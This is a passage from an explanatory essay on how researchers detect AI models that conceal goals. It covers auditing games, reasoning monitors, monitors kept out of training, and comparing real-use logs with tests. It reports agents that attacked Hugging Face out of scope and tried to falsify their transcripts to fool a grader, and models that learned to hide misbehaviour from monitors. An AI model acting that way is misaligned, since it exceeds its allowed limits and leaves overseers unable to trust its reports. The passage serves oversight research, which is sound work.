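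Researchers also need to know how well their methods detect concealment. They can test this by training some models to hide a known goal, mixing them with ordinary models, and asking a second team to pick them out. If the second team usually fails, finding no concealment in a new model is weak evidence that there is none. The evidence is much stronger if the team usually succeeds, although a model that learned to conceal on its own might be harder to catch.

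A model's written reasoning can be especially informative. METR knew the agents had recognized the attack as out of scope because many of them had written that it was. But developers can spoil this evidence by training on it. Großmann cites research in which training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning encouraged it to hide its misbehavior. Großmann also cites a 2026 study by Kale and colleagues in which monitoring worked less well when agents knew about it. Developers therefore need some monitors they never use in training.

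Records of real use would provide the most direct comparison with a model's behavior in tests. If the model did things in ordinary work that it never did in tests, concealment would become much more plausible. Alignment would become much more plausible if the model behaved equally well in both over a long period and under tempting conditions. The comparison works only if the records are accurate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify their own transcripts because they expected the grader to read them, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Investigators therefore need logs that the agents can't change.
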